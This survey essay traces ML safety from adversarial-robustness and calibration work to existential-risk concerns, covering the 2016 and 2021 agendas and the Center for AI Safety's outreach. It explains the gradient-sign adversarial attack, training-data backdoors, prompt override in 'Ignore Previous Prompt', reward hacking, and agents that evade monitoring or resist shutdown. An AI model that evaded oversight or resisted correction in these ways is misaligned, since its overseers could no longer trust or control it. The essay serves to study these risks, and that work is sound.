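# ML Safety as a Research Program Between Reliability Engineering and Existential Risk

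## The two research traditions and their terms

ML safety is a research program in machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) outlined the program as four problem areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety). It defined the field as ML research that makes the technology's adoption more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

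ML safety draws on two older research traditions. Reliability researchers try to make ML systems perform as intended when conditions are unusual, shifted or hostile. Existential-risk researchers study whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. ML safety may have joined the two, so that progress in one counts as progress in the other, or it may only have given them a common name.

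The definition leaves this open. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat "long-tail risks" as roughly a synonym for catastrophic risks, and so place the agenda among accounts of AI safety that center on catastrophe. Yet the agenda's own examples of the long tail include a stop sign on somebody's shirt, which a self-driving car should ignore. Because the phrase covers both this kind of case and the end of civilization, two fields can share it without having a subject in common.

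### Reliability research before 2021

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the hypothetical case of an autonomous car that reads a slightly altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change that would most increase a network's error and found changes that people could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

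Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of its *n* inputs shifts by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the output rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The change in output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the output rises by 7.

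Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them to behave almost linearly because that makes training easier, and much the same trick works on them. The attacker computes how the network's error J changes with each input value, keeps only the signs, and adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

to the picture x, where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the right answer. A shift of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. With a far bigger shift of 0.25, a network for handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered images cut that error rate to 17.9%, though the remaining mistakes still came with 81.4% confidence. Attacks and defenses have followed one another ever since, and theorists are still at work on the phenomenon, as in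 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A model can fail confidently even when nobody is attacking it. A digit classifier gives one of ten answers whatever picture it receives. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to such a classifier, its average confidence was 91%. This is partly because the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, so a small lead in score becomes a large lead in probability.

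Their remedy was to use the top probability to detect foreign inputs, since it tends to be lower for them than for familiar inputs even when both are high. They scored this method by the chance that it ranks a random familiar input above a random foreign one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 95% at telling a standard set of small object photographs from pictures of scenes. With a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, it scored only 61% at detecting text from weblogs, which differs much less from the training material. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave AI safety as a reason for the work, five years before the 2021 agenda.

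Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the stated confidence. To measure the shortfall they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaged the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. A five-layer network of a 1998 design came out well calibrated. A 110-layer network of a 2016 design was more accurate and clearly overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest a reason: once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss by pushing its confidence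 up.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. It divides a model's raw scores by one number that engineers fit on held-out data, so it relies on later inputs resembling that data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model it compared, even after temperature scaling. The method is therefore weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where an operator most needs to know whether to trust the model.

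In all of this work, researchers know the right answer, for example that an image shows a stop sign, and they study why the network's output fails to match it.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposes a way to tell safety problems from other errors, based on ideas from general engineering. It defines safety as the reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remove.

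Standard machine learning picks the model with the lowest average error on its training examples. Varshney objected that this accounts for risk but not uncertainty. The training data may come from a different population than the cases the model will be used on. Some regions of the input space may contain no examples, so the model's behavior there depends on its built-in assumptions. A hospital may use the model on only a handful of patients, and a low average error over millions of cases doesn't guarantee a low error for those few. The usual error measure also compares predictions with the truth without accounting for how much a mistake harms a person. These problems matter for medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, but they matter little when a video service is choosing a compression level.

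Varshney took no position on how far AI would advance, and allowed that ML systems might be mere tools or might soon surpass human intelligence. An existential catastrophe would fit his definition, as a harm of the greatest severity and unknown probability. But his remedies, such as interpretable models or a "reject option" that hands doubtful cases to a person, address problems in diagnosis and lending. Whether they would also restrain a system more capable than its overseers is a separate question.

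### The existential-risk tradition

The central claim here is that a sufficiently capable system pursuing the wrong goal could escape correction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual argument. As AI systems grow more capable, they become more agentic, meaning they take long sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Designers find it hard to specify goals exactly, and some systems built with reinforcement learning, which trains them with rewards, already satisfy a goal as written without doing what its designers intended. Some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, are also useful for many different goals. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reasons to act in ways that conflict with human interests, whatever that goal was.

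Staying switched on is one of these intermediate steps. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) traces this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 listed self-preservation among the subgoals that most objectives would produce. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues used "corrigible" for an agent that lets people switch it off, and showed how to alter an agent's goal to make it indifferent to the switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* instead makes the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the robot's owner, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the owner, who will stop the action if it is bad, is worth 5 on average. So the robot does best to let her control the off switch. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 has no such incentive, because it gains nothing by waiting and loses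 something if the owner mistakenly stops the action.

Unlike a measured error rate, this evidence shows what an ideal agent would do under stated assumptions. Readers who doubt that trained networks resemble such agents can reject the conclusion even if they accept the arithmetic. The formal work is also unfinished. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) continues the search for goals that would guarantee corrigibility, starting from a one-round game in which the agent can disable the switch, wait for the human or shut itself off.

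The contrast with reliability research is still sharp, because better perception and steadier performance do not correct a wrong goal. They may make things worse, since a system that makes few mistakes pursues its goal more effectively.

### One list in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers both kinds of problem. It discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design of an AI system. It lists five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

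| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective omits things that matter |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the candy wrappers | The true objective costs too much to check often |
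| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning by trial is itself dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The training data do not cover the new setting |

The last row is reliability research under another name, and its discussion again covers models that are confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. The first two rows are close to the concerns of the existential-risk tradition. Under side effects, Amodei and colleagues cite work on keeping an agent from blocking its own shutdown. Under reward hacking, they discuss "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that computes its reward.

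One item on the list connects the two traditions technically. If a neural network supplies the reward, an agent that maximizes reward is in the position of an attacker searching for adversarial examples, and the robustness of the reward network determines whether the agent learns the intended task or a loophole. Existential-risk researchers therefore have a reason to care about adversarial robustness, even though it looks like a problem in image recognition.

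Elsewhere the word "accident" carries most of the weight. It groups the problems by their result, and a shared result does not imply a shared remedy. The paper also left the larger stakes mostly outside. Its authors thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and could make it needlessly speculative, and they called the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge. They described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies very advanced AI, as working at a more philosophical level and, to that date, with little attention to modern machine learning. So the older tradition's problems entered the list, while its main reason for working on them stayed in the background. (Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized the paper from the side of safety engineering.)

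### Reliability, safety and security

A system is reliable if it consistently does its specified task. It is safe if it causes no serious harm, whether or not it does that task. It is secure if it resists an adversary.

In one version of the cleaning robot example, the robot is reliable but unsafe. Its designers reward it for clean floors and for speed. It never breaks down, never mistakes a shadow for dirt, and finishes on time every night. But its objective leaves out electrical equipment, so it mops over a live socket whenever the shortest route crosses one. Improving its cameras or motors would only make it do this more consistently, because the underlying fault is in the objective. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

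The reverse case, which Varshney calls "safe fail," is familiar from engineering. For example, when a fuse blows, the machine stops and nobody gets hurt. Similarly, a diagnostic model that refers half its patients to a doctor may be safe, even though it is a poor substitute for the doctor.

The robot could fairly be called unreliable, because nobody intended it to mop a socket. If reliability means meeting the written specification, however, a wrong goal is not a reliability failure, and the two traditions study different failures. Defining reliability as meeting the designer's full intention would make a wrong goal one more reliability failure. That definition makes ML safety look unified, but it doesn't settle whether the methods for one kind of failure work on the other.

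Security overlaps with both. A stranger who tapes a printed pattern to the wall to make the robot misread the room is attacking its security, and the robot may finish late or start a fire as a result. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats adversarial examples both as a sign of unreliable learning and as a security risk. Amodei and colleagues left security off their list of accidents and also distinguished it from abuse, in which the attacker controls the AI system and uses it against others. The 2021 agenda covered attackers and misuse as well as accidents.

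### The program from 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared in 2021, and *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays by Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks on how to pursue such research, followed in 2022. Courses, workshops, prizes and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, developed around the program. In a 2025 article, Harding and Kirk-Giannini treated "ML safety" as one of several names for the whole field of AI safety. They classed work on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and calibration as efforts to make the components of AI systems more reliable.

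Four groups disagree about what the program achieved. Its founders hold that reliability and existential risk are parts of one problem. Alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the right goals, doubt whether reliability research addresses the danger that worries them most. Critics from AI ethics (research on fairness, accountability, labor, power and present harms) and from mainstream machine learning question the place the program gives existential risk. Safety engineers, whose discipline grew up around aircraft and nuclear plants, ask how much of their practice the program adopted along with their vocabulary.

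## The four problem areas of the 2021 agenda

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Steinhardt and Schulman had also helped write the 2016 list. The first version appeared in September 2021, and Hendrycks and colleagues revised it until June 2022, renaming the fourth area from "external safety" to "systemic safety".

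"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML safety with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. It concentrates on problems that are expected to get worse as models become more capable, or to get harder during the 2020s for some other reason. Models misleading their overseers might well qualify, since a more capable model would presumably be better at it. A digit classifier's misreading of a sloppy 7 would not qualify if a larger network could read it correctly.

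### Three reasons to start early

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety work has little effect if it begins late, because by then engineers have built unsafe choices deep into the system. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft by Frola and Miller, who found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that. It also takes time for other people to find faults in safety methods. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colors are enough for any map, and no one found the error for years.

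*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also questions whether engineers can rely on existing software methods. A programmer writes explicit instructions, so she can often trace a failure to a few lines and patch them. A neural network's behavior comes from numerical weights set during training. It has no separate modules, and no short patch would make it error-free. Engineers test it case by case, which tells them little about the cases they haven't tested. Earlier safety methods for electromechanical hardware likewise did not carry over to the new problems of software.

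This argument is in slight tension with the 75% figure, which comes from aircraft. The figure may hold for ML systems too, but Frola and Miller did not study any, and retraining a model is easier than rebuilding a wing.

Competition also rewards shortcuts. To keep pace with competitors, Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators tend to write strong rules only after a disaster, and even then, lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can hold them back. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a large research community will develop safety methods in advance, so that companies can adopt them cheaply and regulators can require more. This assumes that cost is a large part of what keeps companies from adopting safety methods.

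### Four ways to reduce a risk

An appendix to the paper uses the example of a wet floor to explain the division into four areas. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to a hazard, just as a young adult who slips is less likely to get hurt than an elderly person. Monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people off the wet patch, and systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor sooner. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, so its counterpart would be a floor that does not get slippery.

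### Robustness: rare events and adversaries

The agenda's main example of a rare event is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, created a feedback loop, and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Matching human performance on such events would not be enough, since people also coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

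Researchers already had benchmarks for changed conditions, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted harsher ones, with fewer "mild" shifts that slightly reduce a model's accuracy and more "wild" shifts that reduce it a lot. One proposed test was an interactive environment in which random shocks permanently alter what happens afterward, so an agent cannot wait for things to return to normal. They also wanted researchers to study competent errors, such as a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight but books one to the wrong destination. Such an error looks more like a wrong goal than poor perception, so reliability engineering and existential risk research already overlap in robustness, the most traditional of the four areas.

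On adversaries, their complaint is that researchers had settled on too narrow a game. Most studies let the attacker make only tiny changes to an image. If δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ are the changes to its *n* pixel values, the usual rule is

(|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

for some small ε. With p = 2 the left side is ordinary distance. As p grows without limit it approaches the largest change to any single pixel, which is the quantity that Goodfellow and colleagues capped in their attack of 2014.

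Real attackers need not follow this rule. Someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past a filter can rotate it a few degrees. The rotation may break the rule by changing many pixels by large amounts, although any viewer can see that it is the same picture. Malware need not resemble a harmless program either, as long as the detector misses it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want tests that include attacks people can see and kinds of attack the defender did not know about beforehand. Such a benchmark might let a team train its model against some distortions and then score it on others. They also suggest defenses outside the standard game, such as comparing the views from a car's several cameras to find inconsistencies in an adversarial image.

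### Monitoring: what operators need to know

Monitoring research is meant to help the people who operate ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that organizations like those that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control may one day operate powerful ML systems, and they ask what those operators would need.

Anomaly detectors can warn operators of unfamiliar situations. They can also flag misuse, because malicious users have a reason to try methods that nobody has seen. A detector has to catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, which is difficult when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Operators then get about 100 false alarms for every real one, and may soon start ignoring the alarms. In 2021, detectors for large images could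 not reliably flag unfamiliar kinds of random noise. The proposed work includes testing detectors in realistic settings such as network intrusion, malware and biosafety, and building detectors that distinguish harmless anomalies from possible hazards.

Calibration belongs here because operators also need to know when to override a model. The paper's example is a forecast of a "70% chance of rain". Suppose it rains on 70 of the 100 days when a model makes that forecast, and on 75 of the 100 days when it forecasts 90%. The 70% forecasts are calibrated, but the 90% forecasts are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

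Suppose a roofing crew cancels work whenever rain is at least 80% likely. It will cancel on all 100 days with a 90% forecast. Since the real chance of rain on those days was 75%, by its own rule the crew should have worked on all of them.

Calibration is a weak standard on its own, though. It rained on 145 of the 200 days, so a model that forecast a 72.5% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the crew choose its days. Hendrycks and colleagues regard calibration on unfamiliar data as the greater challenge. They also want language models to attach calibrated confidence to whole sentences and to express conditional forecasts, such as that an event has a 60% chance if another event happens and a 25% chance if it does not.

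Honesty comes under monitoring because an operator can oversee a model better if its statements match what it has learned. The language models of 2021 produced fluent but fabricated explanations, and gave different ones when a user asked again. Some gave worse answers than they could have. The proposed test checks for inconsistency, on the reasoning that a model that contradicts itself cannot be asserting only what it believes. This test can catch some dishonesty, but a model that tells the same falsehood every time would pass.

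The last part of monitoring deals with functions that a model's owners do not know it has. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. A face-recognition lock, for instance, might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewelry. The attacker may only need to post a few doctored images online and wait for somebody to collect them as training data. Many products now build on one upstream model, so a backdoor in that model could spread widely. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposes a contest in which some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them, with both sides adapting.

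Other hidden functions arise without an attacker. Larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic although nobody had explicitly trained them to. After an image generator was released, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that large research groups scan models for hazardous abilities with a growing set of tests. Researchers could check a scan by implanting a hidden function and seeing whether the scan finds it. A scan that passes this check could still miss an ability that arose by itself, if such abilities leave different traces in the model than implanted functions do.

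A model might also learn to evade monitoring. In one experiment, computer programs evolved to detect when the experimenter was monitoring them, stayed inactive until the monitoring ended, and then behaved differently. Volkswagen's engineers built cars that evaded emissions tests. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests that an advanced agent trained to win human approval could pick up similar behavior without any malice, because deceiving people sometimes wins approval.

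### Alignment: specifying, optimizing and protecting objectives

The alignment section of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* opens with companies and the economy. Even a perfectly obedient system could serve a bad goal if its owner chose one, and the paper argues that a company's profits, or a country's total wealth, often diverge from what people value. It then turns to four technical problems.

Goals are hard to specify because a system will optimize what people can measure. A website can easily count clicks and viewing time, but it cannot easily measure wellbeing or good judgment. The proposed research would train models to predict what people find pleasant, learn the law, and distinguish clear-cut moral cases from contested ones.

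Even a well-specified goal can be hard to pursue. Something that feels good this week may make the year worse, so a system that promotes wellbeing has to plan over long periods, and its developers have to wait a long time to see whether it worked. Knowing what is right does not guarantee good conduct either. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of sociopaths, who can have this knowledge and still act badly. A large system may also break its objective into parts, and the component in charge of one part may pursue that part at the expense of the whole. Researchers could study the gap between knowing what is right and doing it by putting agents in realistic moral dilemmas in simulated environments and recording their choices.

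Protecting an objective means preventing proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in measure but fails at the goal behind it. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, and it never finished the race. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compared an agent that exploits a learned reward to an adversarial attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making learned reward functions robust to such attacks and regularly testing them for loopholes.

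A stand-in measure can also go out of date as people's values change. The proposals for this problem are much more speculative. One is to build a system that scores well in the philosophy olympiad, a student competition, as a step toward systems that help people find mistakes in their own objectives.

The fourth problem in the alignment section is harm that was neither the designer's goal nor the system's, and the suggested remedies include agents that prefer reversible actions. A single sentence near the end of this discussion covers self-preservation and power-seeking. The alignment section therefore gives very little space to the central fear of the existential-risk tradition, a capable system that resists correction. The monitoring section gives it more, in the passage on models that evade their overseers.

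### Systemic safety: cyberdefense and institutional decisions

In the other three areas, ML is the thing that needs to be made safe. In systemic safety it is mostly the tool.

ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker can take over a well-behaved model by breaking into the computer it runs on. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also warned that ML could make hacking accessible to people without the skills it then required, and that attackers might gain more from this than defenders. It therefore called for clearly defensive research, such as models that find and patch vulnerable code. It also suggested building a system that predicts the next phase of a cyberattack. Researchers could score such a system on how early its warnings come, how many attacks it catches and how many of its alarms are real.

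The other problem is bad decisions by the institutions in charge. Nuclear weapons are a reliable technology, yet misunderstandings during the Cold War brought the world close to disaster several times. Hendrycks and colleagues propose ML forecasting tools for political leaders and military commanders, along with advisory systems that suggest questions a leader has not thought to ask. They suggest testing the forecasting tools on pivotal past events, giving the model only data from before each event. They call the approach speculative and warn that leaders might rely on it too heavily or take more risks because of it.

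This example shows that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* does not assume that making a technology reliable makes it safe. Critics later drew the same distinction when they objected to work done under the program's name.

### How the authors ranked the problems

An appendix rates twelve problems from 1 to 3 on importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress researchers can expect.

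| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversaries | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Calibration and honesty | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Backdoors and emergent capabilities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Specifying values | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Turning values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
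| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Clarifying values | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Institutional decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The importance scale measures how far progress on a problem would reduce catastrophes. A 3 means that progress would directly reduce the more plausible *permanent* catastrophes, which is very close to reducing existential risk, though the main text hardly mentions existential risk. All three monitoring problems get a 3 for importance, and neither robustness problem does. Adversarial robustness, probably the best known of the twelve problems in 2021, is also the only one with a 1 for neglectedness. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls the scores a rough sketch and gives no calculation behind them, so the table is best read as a record of what Hendrycks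 and his coauthors believed at the time.

### What changed from 2016, and what stayed outside

The 2021 paper kept much of the 2016 list. Reward hacking became proxy gaming, negative side effects became unintended consequences, and distributional shift expanded into work on rare events. Safe exploration no longer had its own heading. The clearest additions are backdoors, unexpected abilities in large models, and the area of systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes the difference as a broader view of safety that includes monitoring and systemic effects. That is broadly right, although the 2016 list discussed how a model might recognize unfamiliar inputs, which the 2021 paper treats as monitoring.

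Both papers leave out some neighboring fields. Amodei and colleagues express strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but write about accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise "strongly support" research on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics but leave it out "for purposes of scope". They still touch on some of these subjects, since fairness is one of the values they want models to learn and their alignment section warns that advanced ML could worsen inequality. But they leave out the existing research on these subjects and the people who did it.

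The paper ends by comparing ML with bridges. People don't ask for a "safe bridge", because they take a bridge's safety for granted and engineers design for it from the start. The paper argues that ML researchers should likewise treat safety as part of building a working system, which would leave little need for a separate field of ML safety. The attitude is worth copying, but it is reasonable for bridges because engineers can calculate what load a span will bear. By the paper's own account, ML engineers have nothing comparable.

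### Later uses of the four-part scheme

Hendrycks was the scheme's most faithful user. He and Mantas Mazeika took it up in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where the reasoning about the wet floor becomes a formula:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers hazard, and systemic safety can lower all three. Dishonesty has moved and now appears among the hazards that alignment should reduce. In the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay, Hendrycks and Woodside covered many of the same areas, and a few new ones, from the standpoint of existential risk. Hendrycks also summarized the original four for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2023.

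Other researchers tended to keep the names of the four areas but group problems under them differently. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed a list of problems from AI2050, a funding program of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. They name systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as the key approaches to making AI safe and dependable. They then treat alignment as a separate hard problem because they see the other three as preventing harm from incompetent systems, while alignment concerns competent ones. This restores much of the old division between reliability and existential risk, although Leech and colleagues add that one can view alignment as a kind of robustness problem. They also discuss calibration under robustness rather than under monitoring.

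Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, describe the four areas in their chapter on safety. When they analyze AI assistants themselves, they distinguish failures of capability from failures of goals, which is again closer to the older division.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, lists lack of monitoring and lack of systemic safety as types of risk. However, its categories build on a list from DeepMind, and it puts the detection of unfamiliar inputs under "noise and outliers", while the 2021 agenda puts it under monitoring. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups monitoring with interventions, such as off-switches, under the heading of control. That heading also covers research on how society can withstand AI-enabled disruption and recover from accidents, a much broader subject than the two ML tools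 the 2021 paper offered as systemic safety.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that plan and act, does not use the four-part division in its main categories. It pairs safety with robustness because they share defenses, and security with privacy because both depend on controls such as access rules, encryption and monitoring. It also describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

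## Courses, workshops, prizes and funding

In 2021 Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped that a large research community would develop safety methods before companies needed them. From 2022 he tried to recruit people who already studied or worked in ML into that community. He and his colleagues taught courses, sent a newsletter, ran workshops and offered prize money.

### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022. Hendrycks became its director after his doctorate at UC Berkeley. He notes in *ML Safety*, a talk announcement, that fellowships from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, supported his research.

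In a hiring notice, Oliver Zhang described the center's mission as promoting "safety and x-risk in the broader ML community". He looked forward to a world in which most ML researchers know the arguments for risks from AI and a significant proportion of them work directly on relevant safety problems. This is a clearer target than most nonprofits set, since a survey could test both parts.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, although adversarial robustness is one of the best-established topics in reliability research. Work on reliability and work on catastrophic risk had started to mix, at least in their funding.

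The center's aims soon extended beyond ML researchers. In 2023 it published the Statement on AI Risk, a short public warning with hundreds of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a year-end newsletter, describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI" through research, field-building and advocacy. Recruiting researchers is part of field-building.

### The course and the Scholars program

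Dan Hendrycks began making an online ML Safety course because he thought the 2021 paper was too dense for newcomers. The course has six parts. The first covers hazard analysis, the methods that safety engineers use to trace how accidents happen. The next four follow the paper's four areas, and the last covers existential risk. Existential risk takes up somewhat more than a sixth of the course, because the part on alignment also deals with models that seek power. A student could still take most of the course as an introduction to reliable machine learning.

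In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) taught ML safety to undergraduates through its ML Safety Scholars program. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an evaluation built on models CAIS commissioned, puts the program's budget at $330,000. Almost all of that went on costs that rise with the number of students. CAIS then replaced the program with Intro to ML Safety, in which participants take the online course with discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend. CAIS also gives $2,000 to undergraduates and master's students who find a mentor for ML safety research, according to *CAIS Field Building*, a list of its projects.

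### The newsletter

Hendrycks wrote the first issues of the ML Safety Newsletter himself. In the third, he called the newsletter part of a larger community-building effort and said he wanted it to be "palatable" to ML researchers in general. The contents fit that aim. The newsletter reported that transformers, the design behind modern language models, had no advantage in adversarial robustness or anomaly detection, and that training with fractal images could improve several measures of reliability.

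By the ninth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, CAIS had taken over the writing and the word "accessible" had replaced "palatable". A separate newsletter served readers without a technical background, so ML researchers could follow the technical news without reading much about policy or extinction.

### The NeurIPS 2022 workshop

Large ML conferences let researchers run their own workshops, usually a day of talks and posters on one subject. Hendrycks, Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini ran the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* online on December 9, 2022, as part of NeurIPS. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Carlini had co-written the 2021 paper, and the workshop's four topics were the paper's four areas.

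Announcing the NeurIPS workshop, Dan Hendrycks wrote that to the organizers' knowledge it was the first at a top ML conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The organizers may well have been the first to mention existential risk in the announcement, but long-term safety was not new to such events. An earlier safety workshop was held at ICLR, another leading ML conference. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, reported that 5 of that workshop's 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment. SafeAI (2022), held nine months before the NeurIPS workshop, also set out to cover both short-term and long-term safety.

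People at the 2019 workshop had already discussed the link between reward gaming and adversarial examples. They also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems may not transfer to similar long-term problems, for instance because a near-term fix isn't general enough to help with value alignment.

The 2022 organizers offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. An ordinary robustness study could therefore compete for the second $50,000 if its author added an appendix explaining the connection.

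Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a questionnaire for this purpose, the "x-risk sheet". *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, presents a test of how well language models predict world events and includes a completed sheet. According to the sheet, better forecasts could improve institutional decisions, better decisions lower the risk of conflict, and less conflict reduces the pressure to turn AI into a weapon.

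Each step is plausible, but the sheet includes no estimate of how much any of them matters, and many papers could claim a connection with as many steps. The sheet includes a warning that individual answers do not settle whether a paper is relevant. Filling it in makes an author think briefly about existential risk, which may have been its purpose, but does not change the research.

CAIS did pay awards for such appendices. The conference's page lists the posters but does not mark which ones included an analysis, so readers cannot tell from it how many authors took up the offer.

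Two of the best-paper winners came from different sides of the program. Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won for work on how to penalize an agent for side effects, the first item on the 2016 list, while still letting it finish its task (University of Oxford, *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), whose award is recorded on their company's page, is closer to computer security. It showed that users could override the instructions of applications built on GPT-3.

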